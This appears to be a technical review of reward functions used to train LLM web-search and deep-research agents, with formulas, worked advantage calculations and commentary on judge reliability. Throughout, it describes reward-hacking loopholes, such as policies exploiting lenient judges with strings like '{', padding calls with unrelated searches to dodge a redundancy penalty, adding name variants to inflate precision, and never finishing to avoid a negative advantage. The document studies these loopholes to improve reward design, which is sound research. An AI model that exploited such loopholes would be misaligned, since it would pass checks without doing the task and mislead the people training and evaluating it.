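InfoSeek's rule gives a wrong answer the same reward as a missing one, which Xu and colleagues blamed for the collapse of their F1 agents. It also gives 0 to a rollout with a correct answer but a broken tag, so the update discourages the rollout's good searches as well as the formatting mistake.

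PokeeResearch's bonus breaks the tie, but it favours a bad guess over no answer, as the penalties in Search-R1++ do. Admitting uncertainty wouldn't help the agent either, because under the project's published instructions the judge marks answers containing "maybe" or "not sure" as incorrect.

Leaving some rollouts out of the batch is a possible weak point in the Salesforce recipe. When some rollouts in a group succeed, a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, but a rollout that runs out of space gets no update, so an agent is better off not finishing than answering wrongly. Whether agents learned to exploit this is unknown, and the division by length may have limited the problem by keeping rollouts short.

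None of the four rules takes into account how the agent reached its answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the agent guessed it, recalled it from memory or found it through a careful chain of searches.

### How reliable are the judges?

Of these three projects, only PokeeResearch reports measuring judge error. Wan and colleagues had the 1,176 answers graded by both Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini Flash, which stood in for human graders. The two models agreed on 97.6% of the answers. The team then checked the 28 disagreements by hand and found that Flash-Lite had wrongly accepted 4 answers and wrongly rejected 11, while Flash had wrongly rejected 13. The team concludes that a very cheap model may be good enough to judge these answers.

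That seems right for ordinary answers, and the judge is clearly better than F1 on the cases in the first table. But 15 errors is a minimum, because the team checked only the answers on which the models disagreed, and two models from the same family may well make the same mistakes.

Small error rates in the judge also matter more on hard questions. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, about one reward in a hundred goes to a wrong answer. If it is right 5% of the time, about one in six does (0.0095/(0.05 + 0.0095)).

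PokeeResearch's showcase contains what looks like a judging error. The agent, which checks its answers before submitting them, is asked what the Heart of Midlothian was in Walter Scott's novel. It correctly answers that it was the Old Tolbooth prison in Edinburgh, then rejects this answer for not stating that the phrase is also the novel's title, and starts again. The paper presents this as a successful correction. A 7B model checking itself without a reference has a harder task than the reward judge, but the example shows how easily a judge can mistake a plausible objection for a valid one.

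None of the three projects describes an agent that learned to exploit its judge. Wan and colleagues argue that judging answers by meaning makes reward hacking less likely. Their tests were poorly suited to detecting it, though, because the 2025 version scored its benchmarks with Flash-Lite, the model that the revision names as the reward judge. An agent that learned to fool this judge would also have scored higher on the benchmarks.

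Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) showed that this can happen in mathematics. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, they trained a 1.5B model with GRPO against judges that compare an answer with a reference. Some of these judges accept just "{" or "Thought process:" as a correct answer. One judge had 97.9% accuracy on the model's ordinary answers but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the policy learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard questions. Another had only 93.3% accuracy but accepted "{" on 13% of problems, and the policy exploited it in one of three runs. Accuracy on ordinary answers, which is the kind of figure the Pokee team measured, was therefore a poor guide to which judge would resist exploitation.

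This result calls for caution because the model almost never produced such strings by itself. Lyu and colleagues planted them in its fine-tuning data, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps in the runs without planted strings. Most of the judges were small, and Flash-Lite was not among them. The role of difficulty is the finding that applies most directly to research agents. All the exploitation occurred on hard questions, which deep-research projects choose on purpose. On these questions, a false "correct" is often the only success in its group and therefore gets a large advantage.

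Lyu and colleagues could predict which string a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the untrained policy produced each string by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the string with the highest product was the one exploited first. Measuring how often the untrained policy produced each string took 4,000 sample answers, about 5% of the number generated in one training run.

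## Alibaba's agents: from WebDancer to Tongyi DeepResearch

Between May and October 2025, Alibaba's Tongyi Lab published at least eight papers on training search agents. The agents build on Qwen models and alternate between thinking and calling tools, and most of them train with a model judge instead of string matching. The reward changed several times across the papers, but only one paper tests a reward change in isolation.

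### A tenth of the reward for format

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, scored each rollout with a weighted sum:

$$R = 0.1 \cdot R_{\text{format}} + 0.9 \cdot R_{\text{answer}}$$

The format score and the answer score are each either 0 or 1. The format score is 1 only if the whole output follows the tag format and every tool call is valid JSON. The answer score depends on whether a judge based on Qwen-72B-Instruct decides that the response is correct. Wu and colleagues chose a judge because they distrusted string matching and also used judges for testing. They gave the format score a small weight because the model had already largely learned the format during SFT.

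On GAIA, agents fine-tuned on short reasoning produced invalid output in 0.65% to 4.2% of attempts, compared with 13% to 21% for agents fine-tuned on long reasoning. The invalid output was often repetition that overran the context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once). A check on tags and tool calls addresses this problem only indirectly.

Two months later, *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula for a different stated reason, to avoid reward hacking. The paper doesn't describe a hack, and it isn't obvious which one the format term would stop. One candidate is invented tool results, since Wu and colleagues had noticed that models with long reasoning sometimes made up what a tool would return. A format check might catch a rollout that writes its own results.

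The penalty discourages carelessness, but it would hardly stop a hack that worked well. Suppose the judge accepts a well-formed rollout's answer with probability p and a malformed one's with probability q. Their average rewards are 0.1 + 0.9p and 0.9q, so breaking the format increases the average reward whenever it raises the chance of acceptance by more than 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points.

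A more immediate problem for WebSailor may have been its reference answers, which determine 0.9 of the reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of their synthetic questions have several answers that fit. A judge given only one of them will mark the others wrong. One of the paper's two sample questions asks for a piece of music closely associated with a South American capital. The reference answer, "the Rue de Rivoli", is the name of a street in Paris and looks like a mistake.

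Wu and colleagues relied on dynamic sampling to limit this kind of damage. If the reference answer is wrong, usually no rollout matches it, and the training software leaves the question out. This fails when one rollout matches a wrong answer by luck. If it is the only match in WebDancer's group of 16, that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87.

### How a small weight becomes a large one

Both projects divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes the weight of 0.1 misleading. If all the answers in a group are wrong, only the format score f can vary, and the weight cancels out:

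$$A_i = \frac{0.1 f_i - 0.1\,\text{mean}(f)}{0.1\,\text{std}(f)} = \frac{f_i - \text{mean}(f)}{\text{std}(f)}$$

If eight rollouts all give wrong answers and one of them has a broken tag, the seven well-formed rollouts each get an advantage of +0.38 and the malformed one gets −2.65. Seven right answers and one wrong one would produce the same advantages. The advantages would also be the same if the format reward had a weight of 0.001.

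| Group of eight | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 5 wrong, all well formed | 1 / 0.1 | +1.29 / −0.77 |
| 8 wrong, 1 of them malformed | 0.1 / 0 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 right, 1 of them malformed | 1 / 0.9 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 1 right, 6 wrong, 1 wrong and malformed | 1 / 0.1 / 0 | +2.63 / −0.33 / −0.66 |

When a group contains both right and wrong answers, as in the bottom row, the weight works roughly as intended. The malformed rollout fares somewhat worse than the other wrong ones, but the right answer dominates the update. The division has its most perverse effect when all the answers are right, because it strongly discourages a rollout that found the correct answer.

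WebDancer avoids the misleading cases by keeping only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This excludes the groups in the table's two middle rows from the update, so the format score affects training only in groups where the answer score also varies.

It is less clear whether WebSailor avoids groups whose rewards differ only because of formatting. Its formula sets the same condition, but the text treats this as equivalent to removing groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. The two rules differ when the reward scores both format and answer. A group of eight wrong answers, one of them with a broken tag, has a standard deviation of 0.033, so the second rule would keep it. WebSailor also fills emptied places in the batch with copies of the surviving groups, so such a group could count twice. If 1% of rollouts are malformed, about 8% of groups of eight contain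 at least one, and at 13% about two thirds do. The effect on training would depend on which rule the software applied.

### Three rules from one premise

By October 2025, Alibaba's main project had dropped the format term from its reward. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a 0/1 reward based only on whether the answer is correct. Supervised fine-tuning has already taught the model the format, which is nearly the same reason Wu and colleagues gave for setting the format weight at 0.1.

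In the same month, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, drew the opposite conclusion from it. Their rule sets the whole reward to 0 after a format error, even if the answer is right. They consider this strictness justified because the model already knows the format from SFT. (Their rule also gives some wrong answers partial credit.)

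| Recipe | Right answer, malformed | Wrong answer, well formed |
|---|---|---|
| WebDancer and WebSailor | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1, if the answer is readable | 0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0 to 0.3 |

If SFT works as well as the three teams assume, format errors are rare and the choice of rule hardly matters. None of the teams compared the rules directly.

Tongyi DeepResearch had also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. That change alone would have kept the influence of a 0.1 format term small. Alibaba's published results aren't enough to separate the effects of the two changes.

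### Format collapse

Format problems continued after the format reward was dropped. *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on all failed rollouts made the process much less stable and could lead to "format collapse" after extended training. The Tongyi DeepResearch team calls the same problem "policy collapse". Neither team describes what the broken output looked like.

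Both adopted the same fix, excluding some failed rollouts from the loss. Their only example is a rollout that reaches the length limit without a final answer. They don't say which other kinds of failure they excluded or how many rollouts this affected.

Punishing failures may damage the format because most failed rollouts are probably well formed. A negative advantage makes every token in a rollout less likely, including the tags and correctly written tool calls, which look the same in successful rollouts. Both projects also count every token equally in the loss, so a long rollout has more influence than a short one.

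Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, four end in wrong answers and two run out of space. The six that finish make 20 tool calls each, and the other two make 100 each. Without division by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If each call is weighted by its rollout's advantage, the successes encourage well-formed tool calls by 2 × 20 × 0.75 = 30 units. The wrong answers discourage them by 4 × 20 × 0.25 = 20 units, and the unfinished rollouts by 2 × 100 × 0.25 = 50. Overall, the update discourages well-formed tool calls. If the unfinished rollouts are left out of the update, it encourages them.

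This is only a possible explanation, and neither team tested it. When a model almost always writes its tags correctly, each tag also changes the model very little, so the damage would take many steps to build up, which would fit a collapse late in training. Salesforce's SFR-DeepResearch limited the influence of long rollouts by dividing the advantage by the number of steps, which would also help here.

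### When never finishing costs nothing

As in Salesforce's recipe, leaving out unfinished rollouts can make not finishing better for the agent than answering wrongly. Whether it should still answer depends on its chances. Let m be the average reward in the group, and suppose the agent has a chance p of being right if it answers now. Without division by the standard deviation, the expected advantage of answering is

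$$p(1 - m) + (1 - p)(0 - m) = p - m$$

If the loss includes unfinished rollouts, running out of space has an advantage of −m, so answering is never worse. If the loss excludes them, running out of space has no effect on the policy, and answering is favoured only when the agent's chance of success, p, is greater than the group's average, m.

If half of the rollouts get a question right, an agent that has followed a false lead and has a 20% chance of being right can expect an advantage of −0.3 for answering and 0 for searching until the limit. It therefore has an incentive to keep searching, which is useful only if it finds better evidence. If it reaches the limit, the user gets nothing after dozens of tool calls, not even an explicit "I don't know".

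The strength of this incentive depends on whether the excluded rollouts still count towards the group average, which WebSailor-V2 and Tongyi DeepResearch do not specify. In Zhao and colleagues' recipe, they do. If two of eight rollouts are right, three are wrong and three run out of space, the average is 0.25. Each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so the finished rollouts together receive 2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +0.75. Training therefore favours finishing overall, although it still discourages weak guesses. If the unfinished rollouts did not count, the average would be 0.4 and the total would be zero.

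One experiment suggests that the agents did not learn to prolong their work until they reached the context limit. The Tongyi DeepResearch team trained models with context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens. All three trained on questions selected to suit the 64,000-token model, so many would have been hard to solve in 32,000 tokens. During training, responses became longer at the 64,000 limit, stayed about the same length at 48,000 and became shorter at 32,000.

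The team attributes this to the zero reward for attempts that don't fit, which pushes the model towards more concise solutions. If those attempts were excluded from the loss, however, their zeros could have this effect only by lowering the group average, thereby raising the relative reward of the successes that did fit. Falling length is also indirect evidence, since easier questions alone could cause it. The share of rollouts that end without an answer would be more informative, but the team plots only reward and length for this experiment.

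### What reinforcement learning added

Reinforcement learning raised WebSailor-V2's score on BrowseComp from 24.4 after SFT to 35.3, on the Chinese version of BrowseComp from 28.3 to 44.1, and on GAIA from 66.0 to 74.1. WebSailor-V2 started from a reasoning model, and these gains were larger than WebDancer's results had suggested for such models. Wu and colleagues had found only marginal gains in accuracy for their WebDancer agent based on QwQ-32B, also a reasoning model, and concluded that further reinforcement learning might do little for models of this kind.

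These gains show that the second stage worked as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the comparison is between agents with and without reinforcement learning, and there is no run with a different reward. The description of the algorithm doesn't define the reward, but it closely resembles the description for Tongyi DeepResearch, so a 0/1 answer reward is likely. The second stage also introduced a changing supply of questions and a carefully managed set of web tools, and it excluded some failures. Any sensible answer reward might have produced most of the improvement.

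Li and colleagues consider the data and the stability of the environment more important than the algorithm. When they trained the agent directly on BrowseComp's test questions, the results were much worse than with their synthetic questions, even though they also use BrowseComp for testing. They suspect that BrowseComp's questions are too few and too varied to learn from. They give no scores for this run, so it is hard to know how much weight to put on it.

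WebDancer and WebSailor use the same reward formula, and both teams trained a version of Qwen2.5-32B. The WebDancer model scored 2.5 on BrowseComp and the WebSailor model scored 10.5. WebSailor's harder training questions and different example rollouts for SFT are much more likely than the reward to explain the gap. The final Tongyi DeepResearch model is even harder to analyse, because Alibaba made it by averaging the parameters of several trained variants, so its scores can't be attributed to a single training run.

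*WebShaper* (2025), which is mainly about generating questions, describes its training as similar to WebDancer's but gives no reward formula in that description. Reinforcement learning raised the GAIA score of the 32B Qwen2.5 model by 7.8 points and that of the 72B model by 13.5. For QwQ-32B, the paper gives the same score of 53.3 in its comparison of SFT datasets and in its main results, so reinforcement learning apparently contributed nothing to that agent's published score. It is also uncertain which algorithm was used. The paper presents it as GRPO, but *ORBIT* (2026), a later paper on generating data for search agents, lists it as DAPO, the GRPO variant that WebDancer used.

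### Rewards for images and long lists

*WebWatcher* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions about images. Its reward gives the format a weight of 0.2 and the answer 0.8, and the judge can award partial credit. The advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation, so its size still reflects these weights. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong and one rollout is malformed, that rollout gets an advantage of −0.1875 and the others get +0.0125. If all 16 rollouts are well-formed and only one answer is right, that rollout gets +0.75.

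When the team skipped SFT on example rollouts, the agent's score stayed near zero for many steps. They blame format errors in tool calls, which they say eliminated the reward. Under the reward formula, however, such an error lowers the reward by only 0.2. The failed calls probably lowered it more by leaving the agent without the information it needed. With SFT first, scores started higher, but reinforcement learning then raised them steadily on only one of three benchmarks. On the other two, scores fluctuated without a clear trend.

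*WebLeaper* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward for a different reason. Its questions ask for long lists, such as everyone who has won two particular literary prizes, along with facts about each person. A 0/1 reward gives almost no guidance on such tasks, because an agent with an 80% chance of finding each of 20 items will produce a complete list in only about 1% of attempts.

String matching has the familiar problem that it treats "USA" and "United States" as different. Tao and colleagues also found a judge unsuitable for this job, because it grades a long list inconsistently in one pass and costs too much if it grades every item separately. They therefore match items by type. A person's name might need a near-exact match, while a judge might assess a more abstract item. Precision P is the average match score of the items the agent found, and recall C is the average match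 score of the items in the reference. The reward combines them:

$$R = (1 + \omega^2)\,\frac{P \cdot C}{\omega^2 P + C}$$

With ω = 1, P and C count equally. If the reference has 20 items, an agent that finds 10 of them and nothing else has P = 1 and C = 0.5, so it gets a reward of 0.67. An agent that collects 200 names, including all 20 correct ones, has P = 0.1 and C = 1, and gets 0.18. A higher ω favours completeness, and with ω = 2 the rewards are 0.56 and 0.36. Tao and colleagues call the system hybrid because it keeps the older rewards, many of them 0/1, for questions from other datasets.

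The precision term is a sensible guard against collecting names indiscriminately, but it may have a gap. An agent with ten right and ten wrong names has a precision of 0.5. If it adds three alternative spellings of each right name, 40 of its 50 entries match and its precision rises to 0.8, unless the software merges duplicates. The definitions also count everything the agent obtained during its search, so it might earn credit for items it found but never reported. Tao and colleagues describe no such behaviour. Their introduction presents search efficiency as part of the reward, but the formula contains no term for it.

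The team mixed its data into Tongyi DeepResearch's training set and stopped reinforcement learning after 135 steps, when its web access ran out. Scores rose from 37.8 to 38.8 on BrowseComp and from 69.9 to 73.2 on GAIA. On WideSearch, a benchmark of list-building tasks, the share of fully correct tables rose from 1.5% to 4.0%, and the F1 score for table rows rose from 23.0 to 31.0. The reward for partial lists plausibly helped most on list-building tasks, but the team didn't test this by training on the same questions with a 0/1 reward.

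### Partial credit for near misses

Zhao and colleagues did make that kind of comparison. They started by observing that a 0/1 reward gives all wrong answers the same score. Suppose a question asks who directed a 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. An agent that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director earns 0, the same as an agent that never identifies the actor.

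Synthetic questions offer a cheap way to tell them apart, because the software that wrote the question already had a list of the people, places and works in the chain. Zhao and colleagues kept this list and checked which of its entries appeared word for word in the agent's thoughts. Among questions with a difference, correct rollouts mentioned more of them than failed ones did on 1,939 questions, and fewer on 487. The reward is

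$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha \cdot g & \text{if it is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{after a format error or if the rollout is too long} \end{cases}$$

where g is the rollout's share of matched entries divided by the highest share in its group. The best results came with α = 0.3.

This recipe divides by the standard deviation, so α, like WebDancer's format weight, cancels out in some groups. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight gives the right answer, one is a near miss with g = 1, and six match nothing. The near miss gets an advantage of +0.41, well below the +2.53 for the right answer. If there is no right answer and the other seven rollouts all match nothing, the near miss gets +2.65, whatever the value of α. This is partly useful, since all-wrong groups would otherwise provide no training signal, and Zhao and colleagues count it as an advantage of their method.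 But varying α therefore tests only its effect in groups with at least one right answer. A run with a tiny α, such as 0.01, would show how much of the benefit comes from the all-wrong groups.

The team trained agents with and without the partial credit on the same 1,000 questions:

| Agent and benchmark | After SFT | 0/1 reward | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BrowseComp | 5.7 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
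| 7B, GAIA | 31.7 | 33.0 | 36.9 |
| 30B, BrowseComp | 10.8 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| 30B, GAIA | 45.0 | 47.6 | 48.5 |

At 7B, partial credit raised scores on these two benchmarks more than the whole 0/1 training stage had, but it added less on the other two, the Chinese version of BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch. At 30B the differences are small, and the gain on GAIA is about one of the 103 text-only questions. Still, the agent with partial credit did better on all four research benchmarks at both sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The 30B agent also made fewer tool calls during training.

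The entries count if they appear anywhere in the agent's thoughts, and wrong names carry no penalty, so an agent could earn partial credit by listing many candidates before it answers. Fewer tool calls don't rule this out, because listing names in a thought requires no tool.

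## Fathom-DeepResearch: rewarding and penalizing searches

Some projects reward an agent for searching, because an agent that searches too little has to guess, while others penalize searches, because many add nothing. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) does both. It trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two stages of reinforcement learning, without SFT. The first stage used WebDancer's formula, with 0.1 for format and 0.9 for a right answer. In the second, the reward also depended on every tool call.

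### Tool calls under an answer-only reward

SFR-DeepResearch reports that its 8B agent repeated identical tool calls while its reward and test score fell. Fathom-DeepResearch cites this failure as a reason for changing the reward. It attributes the repetition to rewarding only the final answer and calls it reward hacking, although the agent's reward went down.

Their own results show a milder problem:

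| Agent | SimpleQA | FRAMES | WebWalker | Seal0 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with search | 67.7 | 27.2 | 17.5 | 6.2 | not given |
| Stage 1, GRPO | 87.8 | 55.2 | 33.8 | 14.4 | 9,000 |
| Stage 1, RAPO | 88.1 | 57.2 | 39.0 | 19.8 | 5,000 |
| Stage 2, answer reward | 88.2 | 58.2 | 43.2 | 21.6 | 5,500 |
| Stage 2, step-level reward | 90.0 | 64.8 | 50.0 | 22.5 | 14,500 |

With GRPO, responses kept getting longer without a matching gain in accuracy, which Singh and colleagues attribute to redundant tool calls. Still, the GRPO agent finished far above the untrained model on all four benchmarks. The final scores can't show whether its accuracy peaked earlier and then declined.

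RAPO, the team's variant of GRPO, used the same answer-only reward but cut the average rollout length by almost half, so the reward can't be the whole cause of the padding. RAPO drops questions that the policy already solves reliably and strengthens the update when few groups in a batch have varying rewards. If every rollout on a question fails, it replaces one with a stored successful rollout from earlier in training.

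Nguyen and colleagues attributed the problem to the weight of long rollouts in the update, and dividing by length fixed it in their agent. But the GRPO loss in the Fathom paper already divides each rollout's contribution by its length, and the responses grew anyway. The division may even have contributed to the growth, because it penalizes a redundant call very little in a long failed rollout. An advantage of −0.8 discourages each call by 0.16 when spread over 5 calls, but by only 0.02 when spread over 40.

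### Labels for every call

In the second stage, GPT-4.1 reads the rollout and labels each call. A search is unique if it covers new entities or facts, and redundant if it closely resembles an earlier query and returns overlapping results. A visit to a new page counts as exploration, and a visit to another page to check a known claim counts as verification. After one such check per claim, further checks are redundant.

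The reward for a right answer is

$$R = 0.1 \cdot R_{\text{format}} + \max(1 - \rho,\ 0.5)$$

where ρ is the redundant share of all calls. For a wrong answer it is

$$R = 0.1 \cdot R_{\text{format}} + 0.2 \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta_S}{8}\right) + 0.2 \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta_Q}{16}\right)$$

Here Δ_S is the number of unique searches minus the number of redundant ones, and Δ_Q is the same difference for page visits.

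A well-formed rollout with a right answer and ten calls earns 1.1 if none is redundant, 0.8 if three are, and 0.6 if five or more are. A wrong answer after four new searches and four new page visits earns 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.5, so it never earns more than a right one. An agent that sends one query, repeats it nine times and then answers wrongly gets 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

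The ablation compares this step-level reward with the answer-only reward, both under RAPO. The step-level reward added 6.6 points on FRAMES and 6.8 on WebWalker, but much less on the other two benchmarks. It also made responses 2.6 times as long, which is surprising because the paper introduces the reward as a way to reduce excessive tool use. Singh and colleagues describe the growth as controlled and free of redundant calls.

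The formula explains the growth well enough. The reward for a wrong answer rises with each new call, up to 8 searches and 16 page visits, and extra calls don't lower the reward for a right answer as long as they are new. Suppose all five rollouts on a question fail, four after four new searches each and one after eight, for rewards of 0.2 and 0.3. After division by the standard deviation, the eight-search rollout gets an advantage of +2, the same as a lone right answer would get. RAPO's stored successes prevent this only on questions the agent has solved before.

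The gains on FRAMES and WebWalker look real, but their source is unclear. The new reward penalizes redundant calls and gives failed rollouts credit for exploring, and no run tests these changes separately. The answer-only baseline was also at a disadvantage. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the stored successes tie the policy to short rollouts, so rollout length under that baseline levelled off below 6,000 tokens. Part of the gain may come from undoing that restriction.

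The redundancy penalty also has a loophole, because it depends on the share of calls that are redundant. A right answer with two redundant calls out of four gets a reward of 0.6. If the agent adds six searches on unrelated subjects, only two of ten calls are redundant and the reward rises to 0.9. The definition of a unique search requires novelty but doesn't mention relevance, so whether this works depends on how strictly GPT-4.1 interprets the definition.

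### DR Tulu's payment for three searches

Shao and colleagues chose a much simpler rule for DR Tulu. A program counts the valid search queries n and computes

$$R_{\text{search}} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

before this term joins the rest of the reward. One search earns 0.33, three earn 1, and ten also earn 1. Without the cap, ten searches would earn 3.33, while the format and citation rewards can't exceed 1 each. Padding could then pay better than careful citation.

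The cap also means that the term has no effect when every rollout in a group makes at least three searches, since they all receive the same reward of 1, which cancels out in the advantage. The SFT examples for report questions averaged between 3.1 and 5.4 tool calls, depending on their source, so many rollouts were probably at the cap from the start, and the reward mainly discouraged making fewer than three searches.

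The program counts only valid, non-empty queries toward the reward. It counts them in the text the model generated, regardless of their content or results. Three searches for the word "the" would qualify, and apparently the same query sent three times would too. During training, the project ran out of search credits, and every search returned an error for a number of steps. As the paper describes the rule, those searches would still have earned the reward.

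The policy shows no sign of having exploited this. The number of tool calls fell early in training, rose slowly, and fell again after thousands of steps. Shao and colleagues suggest that the last drop reflects limits on output length and tool calls. (They give the call limit as 5 in that passage and as 10 in their list of settings.) Their ablations cover the rubrics, the judge and the SFT stage, so the effect of the search reward is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses the same formula but counts all tool calls.

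### Charging for extra searches

The opposite approach gives the highest reward to the right answer with the fewest calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, assume that every combination of question and model has a smallest number of calls that suffices. For PPO, they scale the reward for a right answer by

$$\cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

where m is the number of calls and c sets how quickly the factor falls. For GRPO, they compare m with the fewest calls in any correct rollout on the same question. They report up to 68.3% fewer tool calls at comparable accuracy.

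Wang and colleagues measure success by tool productivity, the number of right answers divided by the number of tool calls. An agent can therefore score higher with fewer right answers: 40 from 50 calls give 0.8, while 60 from 200 calls give 0.3. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that Wang and colleagues' reward could lower exact-match accuracy by 14.2%. That test used a 1.5B model on mathematics with at most one tool call, so it has limited relevance to search.

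Later recipes penalize searches more selectively. *SAAS* (2026) subtracts α for every search when the model can answer without searching. When the model needs to search, it subtracts α only for searches beyond the fewest that sufficed in the group. It applies no penalty to wrong answers or to questions where the need to search is unclear. *LightSearcher* (2025) also records the fewest calls that led to a correct answer, and decays the reward exponentially above that number.

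The table shows the reward several rules assign when all searches are different. The values use c = 4 for Wang and colleagues, and α = 0.05 with a minimum of three searches for *SAAS*. The row for Nong and colleagues gives the bonus in LexiHorizon, which is 0.005 per call, capped at 0.15, then multiplied by an answer reward of 0.9.

| Rule | Applies to | 1 search | 3 searches | 10 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
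| DR Tulu | any report | +0.33 | +1 | +1 |
| Fathom | wrong answers | +0.025 | +0.075 | +0.2 |
| Fathom | right answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nong and colleagues | right answers | +0.0045 | +0.0135 | +0.045 |
| *SAAS* | right answers | not applicable | 0 | −0.35 |
| Wang and colleagues, PPO | right answers | × 0.87 | × 0.59 | × 0.26 |

When a rule penalizes calls beyond the fewest used by any successful rollout, a lucky guess can set that minimum on hard questions. Suppose four of eight rollouts search once and then guess, each with a 20% chance of being right. At least one guess is right in 59% of such groups (1 − 0.8⁴), and a rollout that properly found the answer with five searches is then penalized for four of them. Wang and colleagues' method can carry the minimum over to later epochs, so careful rollouts on that question could keep being penalized because of a single lucky guess.

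### Measurements from 2026

*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tests both rewarding and penalizing tool calls in an agent that answers questions about images. With a reward of +1 for any tool call, the agent searched on nearly 100% of questions, whether or not it needed to. In another run, any tool call multiplied the answer reward by 0.9. The paper calls the resulting agent "tool-shy" because it searched too little even on hard questions.

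The second result is surprising because, even with that penalty, the agent still had an incentive to search on hard questions. Searching increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 11% of its original value. An agent that would be right 5% of the time from memory needs to be right only about 5.6% of the time with search. The agent may have learned to avoid searching on easy questions and carried the habit over to hard ones.

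An agent can learn to make far too many calls when extra calls carry no penalty and any of them might be rewarded. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a 7B chemistry agent was rewarded for making the calls on a reference list and not penalized for others. It made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, about half of them repeats, and in 97% of episodes it used up its budget without answering. This was a reward hack, since the credit for calls was close to its maximum. With a precision term in the reward, the average number of calls came within 0.1 of the number needed. Web questions have no such reference list, so search projects rely on caps, judges and the shortest successful rollout instead.

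Redundancy is common in research agents too. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 GAIA rollouts from two Qwen3.5 models and found a removable or mergeable call in 82.8% of them. Overall, 68% of calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. These figures imply roughly seven or eight calls per rollout, of which two or three were necessary. That probably overstates the waste, because the removable calls include searches that led nowhere, and the agent often had to run those to find that out.

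### Persistence and padding

Rewarding searches is easiest to justify when evidence is hard to find. If each search has a 10% chance of finding the decisive page, three searches find it 27% of the time, ten 65% and thirty 96%. An agent that stops after three will mostly guess, and some of its guesses will be right and receive the full answer reward. Search-R1++ subtracts 0.1 from the reward when an agent never searches, but that doesn't discourage an agent from stopping after one search. *DeepResearcher* didn't reward searches, yet tool calls increased over training as the F1 score rose from 0.375 to about 0.55, and questions with more steps took more calls. This suggests that agents can learn some persistence from the answer reward alone.

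Two arguments for penalizing searches are cost and the limited context window. Fathom's search records use up the model's window of 40,960 tokens, so the team had to extend it to 65,536 for the second model, which turns the records into reports. *CARE-PO* describes agents that repeat a call until they reach the limit and never answer. More searching can also make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Unnecessary searching was worse in reasoning models and deep-research systems, and when search results were noisy.

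On present evidence, a fixed penalty per search seems hard to justify for difficult questions, and an uncapped reward per search is worse. *VideoSearcher* (2026) uses a compromise for questions about videos, rewarding tool use only when the answer is right and penalizing excessive or duplicate searches. Useful searching still increased during training.

### The number of searches and their usefulness

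These disputes would be easier to settle if the rewards directly measured how useful searches were. DR Tulu's program can show only that the agent wrote a query. A rule based on the fewest successful calls can show that another rollout needed fewer calls, but not which calls were unnecessary.

Fathom's judge comes closer to identifying wasted searches by comparing each query with earlier ones, but similarity is an uncertain sign of waste. Nong and colleagues reward extra calls because a search engine that depends on keywords may require several wordings before it returns the right page. If the early attempts return much the same results, the rewordings would count as redundant under Fathom's definition. The two recipes thus treat some rewordings in opposite ways, and either could be right, depending on the search engine.

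*TIPS* (Xie et al., 2026) uses a teacher model to estimate the probability of the correct answer before and after each turn, and rewards the policy with the difference. For illustration, if the estimate for "12th Cavalry Regiment" rose from 0.05 to 0.30, stayed there after a repeated query and then rose to 0.80, the three searches would earn 0.25, 0 and 0.50. These rewards sum to the total change in the estimate, so repetitive searching earns nothing extra. With a 7B model, the method raised the average exact-match score by 11.8% relative to PPO. However, it needs a reference answer, and a search that rules out a false lead may earn little if the teacher already gave that lead a low probability.

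A useful search result helps only if the agent uses it. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes "tool-call hacking", in which an agent makes valid calls and gives right answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools returned. The paper proposes labeling retrieved evidence with identifiers that the agent must refer to as it reasons, so that the reward can depend on the evidence it used.

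## CaRR: rewarding the cited chain of evidence behind a short answer

A 0/1 answer reward gives an agent the same score for a lucky guess as for an answer it researched. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) proposes CaRR (Citation-aware Rubric Rewards) to distinguish the two. CaRR splits a question into single clues and counts how many the agent resolved and backed with a cited page. The count affects the reward only if the final answer is right.

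### Right answers without the research

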